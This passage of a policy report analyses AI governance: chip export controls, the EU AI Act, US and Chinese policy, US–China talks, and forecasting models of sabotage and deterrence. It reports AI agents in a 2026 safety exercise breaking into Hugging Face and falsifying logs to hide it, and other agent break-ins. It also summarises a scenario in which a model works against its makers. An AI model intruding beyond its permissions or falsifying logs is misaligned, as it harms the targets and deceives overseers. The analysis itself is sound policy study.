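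The first rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, soon offered Chinese customers the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly. BIS dropped the data-exchange test in October 2023. By then Chinese companies had legally bought many H800s, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model. Officials could have foreseen that a seller would design a chip to fit the rule, but they corrected the mistake within a year.

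Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has fast memory, so it runs trained models well. Policy on selling the H20, and later the far more powerful H200, changed several times.

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, which halts sales |
| July 2025 | Promises to grant H20 licences |
| August 2025 | Agrees to take 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China |
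| December 2025 | Says it will allow H200 sales, for a 25% share |
| January 2026 | Starts to review H200 applications case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricts the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad |

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the H20 sales by saying that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that Chinese developers would stay dependent on American technology. Opponents replied that Chinese AI companies lack computing power more than anything else. The two sides disagreed partly about aims, because Lutnick gave more weight to American companies' sales and influence than they did.

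The reversals are easier to criticise as choices of means. Denying China chips works only if the limits last, while making China dependent on US chips requires buyers to trust the supply, so switching between the two undermines both. Suppose moving to Chinese chips would cost a Chinese company 10, and a sudden cut-off from Nvidia would cost it 50. It should move if it thinks a cut-off is more than 20% likely, and after April 2025 few Chinese companies can have thought it less likely than that. Lutnick tied the July reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and it did not follow from new evidence about the chip. It may have been a sensible trade, but it served a different aim.

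Nvidia reported that H20 revenue fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter to October, even though the US government had allowed sales again. Chinese regulators had questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. The H200 did little better. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders from the Chinese", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The revenue figures do not show how many chips were shipped, and they exclude smuggled and rented chips.

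Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best chips but could often rent time on them in other countries' data centres. On 15 November, BIS (2026) moved to close this gap with a rule aimed at "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". Under the rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the centre starts serving such customers.

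The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which for each chip is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. DeepSeek said that training V3 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, so 750 H100s would take about five months (2.8 million / 750 / 24 ≈ 156 days). The threshold therefore allows serious research, but 750 chips is tiny by the standards of the leading companies, since xAI's first large data centre had 100,000 H100s in 2024.

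BIS also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted companies headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to limit chip exports to most of the world, which the government had never enforced.

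An organisational model explains the November rule better than the rational-actor model does. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for an agency's own regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, takes this as a sign of a split within the government. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, and had supported a bill to change that, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to impose controls itself. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* relays an Associated Press report that Bessent had complained of delays at Lutnick's department. UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關* reports that Bessent later played down the disagreement.

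The rule also came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, which may have decided the timing, although officials had known about the gap for years. Congress may now take some choices away from the administration. Lawmakers planned to use the December defence bill to increase oversight of chip licences and track licensed chips, according to a newspaper report summarised in UA.News' *China to engage both US parties in Congress*.

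The controls did harm by provoking China, which is the $R$ in the crash-programme calculation. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. Most observers saw this as retaliation for new American chip controls. China suspended the ban in November 2025 after a trade truce. According to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027 even after the November rule, but kept its general licensing system. China can therefore bring the ban back at short notice, which makes $R$ hard to measure and easy for American officials to underestimate.

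On the five questions, the chip controls do well on dissent, most of it public, and on willingness to revise, but badly on having a clear aim. At different times officials have used them to weaken China's armed forces, preserve a general lead, protect Nvidia's market and gain something to bargain with, and no single rule could do all four.

### The European Union's rules

When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, it tied most duties to how people use a system. An AI that sorts job applications, for example, would count as high-risk. Models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, did not fit this approach because they have no single use. European legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models, over objections from France, Germany and Italy, which wanted companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

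Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

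Computing power is a sensible first test because a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts training. But it is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. A common estimate of training calculations is six times the number of parameters (adjustable values) in use, multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

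$$6 \times (37 \times 10^9) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

That is only a third of the threshold, although V3 matched some of the leading models of 2024 on many tests. The law lets the Commission deal with such cases by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk or by changing the threshold.

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, another National Law Review article, gives the new start date as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

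The Commission defended the delay on the grounds that companies could not comply without technical standards, which were late. Civil liberties groups objected that the delay would leave people without protection and reward industry lobbying. Both could be right. The delay was reasonable by the summer of 2026, but legislators had made it likely by fixing the date before anyone had written the standards. The Commission had asked for standards on ten topics. Even if each had an independent 90% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all ten would be ready was only about 35% (0.9¹⁰). Legislators could have avoided the last-minute change by tying the start date to the publication of the standards.

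The delay did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. Critics who see it as a European retreat from controlling the most powerful AI confuse those duties with the ones that were delayed. Many of these critics also disagree with the Commission about aims, since it wants to help European companies compete as well as protect the public. The process that produced the rules for general-purpose models does well on all five questions. Legislators heard strong objections from three governments, compared binding duties with self-regulation, and left room to revise the threshold.

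### The American response to the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

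President Trump at first rejected new guardrails, then turned to a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI). According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but the accord has no legal force. On 4 October, Gizmodo reported, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies, but Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it cannot have been a response to that disclosure.

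The administration argues that heavy rules would hold back a technology in which the United States leads. In Shenzhen in November, Trump called it "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. To the accord's credit, it was in place less than three months after the Hugging Face attack, whereas the EU's law took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

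The accord's main weakness is that a company loses little by breaking it. If ignoring an auditor's warning would save a company $100 million, with a one in four chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $400 million to make ignoring it unprofitable on average. Under the accord, the only penalty is embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. Competition makes this worse, because a company that obeys the auditor may fall behind one that doesn't. OpenAI itself called for mandatory national rules that September, according to Reuters, although a company may want such rules partly to restrain its rivals.

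Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She and Trump have different goals, so their disagreement doesn't show that either is reasoning badly. Even if the administration cares only about staying ahead, it can still be criticized more narrowly for not imposing a legal duty to tell the government about break-ins. Such a duty would hardly slow anyone down, and it would help officials prevent an accident serious enough to turn voters against the whole industry. Outsiders can't easily tell whether officials compared this duty with the accord.

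They did have good evidence. OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, had published detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack in August. Trump's change of course in September could have been a response to this evidence, but the companies' leaders had also been publicly asking for some kind of restraint, and he gave up very little with an accord they were willing to sign.

### China's policy

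In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before China. Whether China is racing depends on whether "racing" means that the Chinese government has a crash programme for AGI, that Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, or only that China wants to lead the world in AI.

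The weakest version of the claim, that China wants to lead in AI, is true. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in 2024 the state created a third national chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The claim about companies is also true of some of them. DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive has spoken of superintelligence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to help them make decisions faster than their opponents.

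Evidence of a government crash programme is much thinner. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets for use: AI agents and AI-equipped devices should reach more than 70% of the relevant users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI development should focus strongly on applications. Since 2023 companies offering generative AI to the public have had to meet strict content rules and, in many cases, pass a security assessment. These requirements slow products but do not apply to research that stays inside a laboratory.

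Chinese spending also looks modest for an all-out race. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors in AI, promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, or less than $18 billion a year. Mint reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $400 billion in 2025, an average of over $100 billion each. But Chinese construction is cheaper, and a secret military project would not appear in company accounts.

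The small number of H200 orders is weak evidence that Beijing is not racing to build AGI. A government that wanted AGI as fast as possible would probably let its companies buy the best chips available. If the chance of so few orders were 30% with Beijing racing and 60% otherwise, someone who began with a 50% estimate that it was racing would lower that to about 33%. The evidence is not stronger because Beijing could be racing and still refuse to depend on a supplier that Washington had already cut off once. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, at least until November.

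Beijing says it wants both development and safety. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Sceptics reply that such statements are easy to make, and that Moscow signed the ban on biological weapons and then broke it on an enormous scale. The statements do prove little, but that is not evidence of a secret AI programme.

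If China's leaders want the best AI soon, refusing the H200 could be a poor way to get it. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are many years behind, so waiting for them would mean a long delay. If the leaders care more about never depending on American chips, refusing makes sense, and the reversals in American policy gave them good reason to want that independence. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether anyone in Beijing argued for buying more. American analysts in the 1950s had similar trouble judging how many missiles Moscow wanted.

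### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published summaries. Talks resumed in New York in September 2026, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led a first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

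After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both sides announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, with the next round due in November. They did not agree on a name for the dialogue. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while Xinhua called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence (*Urgent*, 2026).

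In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the United States and China would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. He expected them to share testing methods and set up a direct way to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, the two countries had agreed to the incident channel only in principle, and how it would work remained unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Officials planned the next round of AI talks for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

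After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the meeting. Neither government has explained which decisions it covers or how anyone would check compliance, and until they do, it is hard to call it a commitment.

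The incident channel could be more useful, because the two governments share the aim. Neither wants a runaway AI agent to start a crisis. Suppose an American agent shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers, and Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that it was a deliberate attack. If Washington would send a warning after 80% of accidents but would send a false one after only 30% of deliberate attacks, a warning should lower their estimate to

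$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 27\%$$

Silence would raise the estimate to 78%. The channel therefore makes an accident more dangerous if Washington does not learn of it in time to send a warning. If Washington learned of only 40% of accidents in time to warn Beijing, a warning would lower the estimate only to 43% and silence would raise it only to 54%, so the channel would hardly help.

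The Hugging Face attack took place on 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its incident report. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would first need domestic systems that require big AI companies to report serious incidents, and then have to agree on when to tell each other. He expected each government to need dedicated technical staff. China's government can order companies to report. In the United States, the White House accord is a weak basis for required reporting because it is voluntary, while California law generally gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

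Sceptics also point out that the dialogue leaves the rivalry unchanged. The American rule on renting chips took effect on the day Trump met Xi, and China had threatened countermeasures two days earlier. Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue and his department helped write the rule, so this is not a case of one agency undermining another. Competing over chips is consistent with trying to prevent accidents, just as the American and Soviet governments limited missile defence in 1972 while they kept building warheads. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Gilad Abiri wants the talks to turn next to what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Caixin, 2026). Agreeing on that would be much harder, because it would affect how fast each country's companies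 can move.

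## How much rationality a forecast should assume

Forecasts of how governments will respond to superintelligence differ in how well they assume those governments will reason. One forecast, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), assumes they will reason well. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which introduced the idea, argues that no great power will let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the system would endanger the other powers whether or not the rival kept control of it.

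### What MAIM asks of a state

For MAIM to prevent a bid for dominance, two governments have to do several things well.

| What has to happen | What it takes |
|---|---|
| A rival notices the project while it can still stop it | Seeing |
| The rival concludes that waiting is more dangerous than sabotage | Judging |
| It makes a threat that the other side believes, and carries it out if necessary | Acting |
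| It uses no more force than it needs | Judging and acting |
| The first state understands the threat and holds back, instead of hiding the project or hitting back | Seeing and judging |

A state would escalate its sabotage in steps, beginning with spying and then secretly tampering with a rival's training data or model. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that run a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not protect itself by burying its data centres, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

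They believe this situation largely exists already and needs no treaty, as long as states recognise it. Any one rival that finds a project unacceptable can put it at risk, which gives the most nervous government a great deal of influence. If three rivals each had an independent 20% chance of attacking, the chance that at least one would attack would be 49% (1 − 0.8³).

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM works only if dangerous AI stays in the hands of rational actors, which is one reason they want to stop chip smuggling. But they also fear that leaders in a race would accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of their AI. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who set the acceptable risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million. A leader who would take a 10% risk of catastrophe to win might not back down when threatened. Sabotage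 could still stop that leader, but the result would then depend on how well the sabotage worked rather than on the leader's rationality.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument for the case in which the United States is ahead in AI and China tries to stop it. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had artificial superintelligence (ASI). If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The probability of all three is therefore about 25%.

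These estimates treat each country as a single decision-maker. Delaney considers this somewhat accurate for China but less so for the United States, where private companies make many important choices. It may overstate China's unity too, since the Soviet Union was also a one-party state, and its ministries, laboratories and armed forces pursued their own interests in both computing and germ weapons. Delaney's 60% estimate for sabotage already allows for some institutional reluctance. If the reluctance were strong enough to halve that figure, the total would fall to about 13%.

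### Whether rivals can see each other's progress

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the United States and China cannot watch each other's AI projects well enough for MAIM to work. Spies and satellites can track chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and leaves little physical evidence. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a strong model that cost much less than its American counterparts. Progress would also be hard to track if it came in a sudden jump or was spread across a dozen or more laboratories. And a country cannot easily tell whether a rival's spy wants to monitor its progress or steal its methods.

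A state that fails to detect a rival's superintelligence project may lose its chance to act, but it may also start a conflict if it mistakes a harmless project for one. AI Frontiers gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and Washington mistaking this for a rush to superintelligence.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance that a rival has a dangerous project. Intelligence agencies would raise the alarm 80% of the time if it did, and 10% of the time if it did not. The chance that an alarm is correct is

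$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 30\%$$

A state that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project about seven times out of ten. If an equally accurate inspection also judged the project dangerous, the chance that it really was dangerous would rise from about 30% to 77%, provided that the inspectors' errors were independent of the spies'.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that escalation is unavoidable if rational states do nothing to cooperate, and that MAIM would at least give those states an agreed set of warnings and a reason to accept inspections. They also think most projections leave months or years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would be enough time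 to respond.

Their reply is right that the problem is not unique to MAIM. But in an ordinary race, a false alarm might make a government spend more on its own AI, whereas under MAIM it might make the government attack, because the government has promised to act on such alarms. The escalation ladder reduces this danger, since a government that begins with a small, deniable cyberattack can still stop if it learns that it was wrong.

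American agencies took 13 months to correct their forecast of Soviet missiles, even with satellite photographs. If automated research led to superintelligence in six months, agencies working at that speed would still be revising their estimates when it arrived.

Critics also say that MAIM has no clear red line, meaning a stage of development that would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as one, and add that a vague threat can deter too. For example, nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear reply, and no rival has tested the limit. The example supports their point, but a blackout is obvious when it happens, while a laboratory can automate its research so gradually that two honest observers might disagree by a year about when it crossed the line.

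The case for MAIM is more convincing on whether governments will notice the stakes at all. Intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on foreign AI companies, and military hackers already prepare attacks on foreign computers as part of their job. These organisational routines make the early steps of MAIM likely even if no leader has thought hard about superintelligence, but they are much weaker evidence that a president would order a missile strike.

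### What the newer models assume

Game theorists usually give each country one mind and one set of values. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between careful development and rushing. Getting AGI first is worth $A$ and getting it second is worth $B$. A careful country has a chance $x$ of beating one that rushes. If either country rushes, both suffer an expected harm of $c$. Each country will rush, whatever the other does, if

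$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

Suppose $A$ is 100, $B$ is 20 and $x$ is 0.3. Rushing against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 80, or 16. If $c$ is 10, both countries rush and each expects 50, although each would expect 60 if both were careful. If $c$ is 20, both being careful is also stable, but only if they trust each other. A country should be careful if the chance that its rival will be careful is above 16/$c$, which is 80% here. If $c$ were 32, the threshold would be 50%.

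Leaders who take the risks of rushing more seriously therefore need less trust in their rivals. But Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments have the same information and the same view of the risks, and that each controls how fast its companies go. In the United States, a president might put $c$ at 30 while the head of a leading AI company puts it at 5, and the model provides no way to choose between the two figures. Abraham and colleagues list private information and unequal payoffs among the features that later models could add.

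The paper also considers a race that lasts many rounds, any of which could bring AGI. Careful development is easier to sustain in such a race if it earns more than rushing does before AGI arrives, because both countries expect to collect those earnings for longer. This advantage shrinks as AGI comes to look imminent, so cooperation that works while AGI seems distant may break down close to the end, even if neither government reasons any worse.

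*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), models a game between the United States and China in which each can sabotage the other. In the basic version, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding repeated play, new "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear when the game includes dangers that build up over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse or uncontrollable AI.

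In their work on MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues also assume rational states that can sabotage each other, but they expect the threat of sabotage to produce a stalemate. The two analyses reach different conclusions mostly because they give the states different options and payoffs. Fearon's theory and *The Manhattan Trap* also assume rational states, and their conclusions differ from both. A forecaster who assumes governments are rational still has to work out what they want and what they think will happen.

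Leaders' beliefs about the advantage of being first seem especially important. In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) say that an all-out race would be driven by the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Economists have not settled whether that expectation is correct. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes one view in which rivals imitate the leader until its advantage fades, and another in which the leader can make its advantage permanent.

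Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against an enemy's AI weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. They call this riding out the transition. The strategy depends less on a rival's judgement than MAIM does, because sturdier power grids and data centres would be useful whether or not the Chinese government had read American intentions correctly. However, China might see stronger defences as preparation for a bid for dominance, much as Moscow and Washington once worried about missile defence.

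In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND similarly proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they make their societies more resilient. He doubts that either could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also thinks that watching for a vague danger would make both sides dangerously jumpy. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so there will be no single moment when attacking looks necessary.

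But Mazarr's alternative also depends on good judgement. He expects leaders to see that progress is gradual, but admits that what they believe will matter at least as much as what is true. During the missile gap, American officials took years to see how slow the Soviet programme was. Mazarr may be right that AI will develop gradually and still be too confident that frightened governments will notice.

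### Scenarios and role-playing exercises

Scenarios can show mistakes officials might make that a two-player model leaves out. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with several colleagues in April 2025. Its governments understand the race fairly well but act late. China's leader commits fully to AI only after American companies have pulled ahead, and then concentrates much of the country's computing power at one secure site. Chinese spies steal an advanced American model. The American president responds with cyberattacks on the leading Chinese developer, but they do little damage because its defences are good.

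Later, a leak reveals evidence that the most advanced American model is working against its makers. A committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to slow down, and the scenario has a separate ending for each choice. In the ending where they carry on, largely out of fear of China, the AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

The governments in *AI 2027* try the kind of sabotage that MAIM predicts, but it fails. They also understand their rival better than their own technology. The scenario is fiction, not evidence, but its mixture of good and bad judgement is plausible, and neither "rational" nor "irrational" describes it well.

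*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which players represent governments and companies trying to develop radically transformative AI. The games took place between September 2020 and July 2024. The organisers found that government policy in the games was slow and mostly reactive. Theft of AI models or secret methods was among the most common events. Players found it hard to reach agreements to slow down, and often deceived each other about them. When a race split the players into national blocs, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

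These results give some support to both models. The governments were slow, which fits an organisational model, but near the end they did roughly what MAIM predicts. A forecaster who saw only the early rounds would have underestimated the chance of an attack.

The games' results are still weak evidence about real states. They come from the recollections of three people who ran the games, and the game creates a race and is designed to make players aware of catastrophic risks. The 43 games took nearly 200 hours, an average of less than five hours each, so players had no time to argue with a treasury or wait for a legal opinion. Even American players had difficulty switching between a president of one party and a president of the other. They presumably found it at least as hard to think like the Chinese Politburo, so the organisers' view that China was generally more consistent and rational about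 risk is mainly evidence of how players imagined China.

RAND's exercises are closer to a real meeting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. They faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin and learned about a week later in the game that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. Players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and many of these were incompatible. They also found that the government had no plan for identifying infected systems and shutting them down.

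The attack on Hugging Face was a milder case of the same problem, because OpenAI took about a week to trace the attack to its own agents. A president who blamed China on the first day could have acted with great care and still attacked the wrong country.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players in a scenario exercise who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. If real officials behave the same way, believing in a first-mover advantage will make a race look urgent to them and also lead them to weaken the checks that could show whether the advantage is real.

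### Combining two models

A forecaster who does not fully trust either model can combine them. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a state has visibly started a bid for superintelligence, and the question is whether a rival will sabotage it. A rational-actor model gives a 60% chance, because the rival has a lot to lose by waiting. An organisational model gives 10%, because the agencies that would have to act have no agreed plan. If the forecaster puts a weight $w$ on the rational-actor model, the combined forecast is

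$$P = 0.6w + 0.1(1-w) = 0.1 + 0.5w$$

| Weight on the rational-actor model | Chance of sabotage |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 50% |

The weight matters a lot here because the models' estimates differ by 50 percentage points. Changing the weight by 0.1 moves the forecast by five points. If the models gave 35% and 30%, the same change would move it by only half a point.

History can help choose the weight, but not very precisely. Suppose a historian studies ten decisions and finds that six pass the five questions used in this report. If she considered every possible pass rate equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), her best estimate of the true rate is (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.58, with a 90% chance that it lies between about 0.35 and 0.80. Using the pass rate as the weight gives about a 39% chance of sabotage, with a range from 28% to 50%.

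This range assumes that the ten cases are typical, and a selection effect could widen it. If historians are half as likely to study a good decision as a bad one, the range for the pass rate rises to 0.52 to 0.89. If secrecy instead makes them half as likely to study a bad decision as a good one, the range falls to 0.21 to 0.67. A forecaster who cannot tell which bias is stronger has to allow for anything from 0.21 to 0.89.

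The estimate also depends on the choice of cases. In the earlier table of technology decisions, only Polaris and the 1972 limit on missile defence got a clear yes on all five questions. Two passes out of seven give a best estimate of 0.33, with a range from 0.11 to 0.60. Studying more cases would narrow the range only slowly. Estimating a rate of about 0.6 to within five percentage points would require roughly 260 independent and typical cases, and there are probably not that many well-documented decisions of this kind.

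Treating the pass rate as the weight is also a problem because a careful government might still not do what a particular rational-actor model predicts. The hydrogen bomb decision, for example, could have passed the five questions whichever side had won, so knowing that it would pass would not have helped a forecaster predict the outcome. A better way to set the weight would be to record each model's predictions for many decisions before looking at the outcomes, and then compare the models' scores.

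### One weight or several

How much rationality a forecaster assumes should depend on the task, because the same government can do one thing well and another badly. In 1959, American analysts were right about the size of the first Soviet intercontinental missile but wrong about the number of missiles. Similarly, a forecaster should expect China's agencies to be better at counting American data centres than at predicting what a president will do with superintelligence. A single weight for every task would miss these differences, though it would be simpler and would stop a forecaster from calling governments rational whenever that suits the argument.

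A forecast should also assume more rationality where governments get frequent feedback on their decisions. Nvidia's sales soon exposed the loophole in the 2022 chip rule, and officials closed it. Tirpitz could not test his fleet without a war. Governments get frequent feedback on hacking because they can see whether an operation got into a computer. But they have no practice at deciding when a foreign AI project has become a threat to their survival.

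The effect of time is less obvious. A government with only a few days may decide without considering alternatives, as some players in RAND's exercise wanted to do. With several years, it can commission studies, but its agencies can also grow attached to a project, as the German navy did. Schafer and Crichlow found that time pressure had little relation to how decisions turned out. A few months may be better than either extreme, though there is little evidence for that.

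A government can carry out a rational plan more reliably when fewer agencies have to agree to it. If an attack needed the consent of four agencies, and each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all four would agree only 41% of the time. With two agencies, both would agree 64% of the time. But a plan that involves fewer agencies also meets fewer objections. The V-2 went ahead partly because hardly anyone outside the German army knew enough to criticise it.

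A forecaster could turn this into a simple rule by starting with a weight of 0.5 and adding or subtracting 0.1 for each of the four features. Hacking a training run would lose 0.1 because it is hard to judge which projects are dangerous, but gain 0.3 because officials would have months to decide, hackers get good feedback, and few agencies need to agree. Its weight would be 0.7. A missile strike on a data centre would have a weight of 0.1, because it involves the same difficulty in judging projects and would probably come in a hurry, without any practice, and after many agencies had argued about it. The next table applies these weights to invented probabilities for three steps on the MAIM ladder.

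| Step | Rational-actor model | Organisational model | Weight on the rational-actor model | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | 95% | 95% | Any | 95% |
| Secretly damaging a training run | 70% | 40% | 0.7 | 61% |
| Missile strike on a data centre | 20% | 2% | 0.1 | 4% |

With a weight of 0.5 for every action, the forecasts would be 95% for spying, 55% for secret sabotage and 11% for a missile strike. Varying the weight by action makes no difference for spying and little for secret sabotage, but it cuts the estimate for a missile strike by almost two-thirds. It is therefore worth doing mainly for drastic actions, where the two models' estimates differ most in relative terms.

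Four adjustable features could give a forecaster too much freedom. There is no evidence in the record that each should count for 0.1, and someone who wanted a high estimate could claim that the feedback was good. Forecasters could limit this by fixing the rule in advance and publishing their scores. A varying weight seems better for forecasters who do this, though a single weight would be safer for the others. Using a single weight means assuming that a government is as good at deciding whether to bomb a rival's data centre as it is at tapping the rival's telephones.

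### Whether AI advice would help

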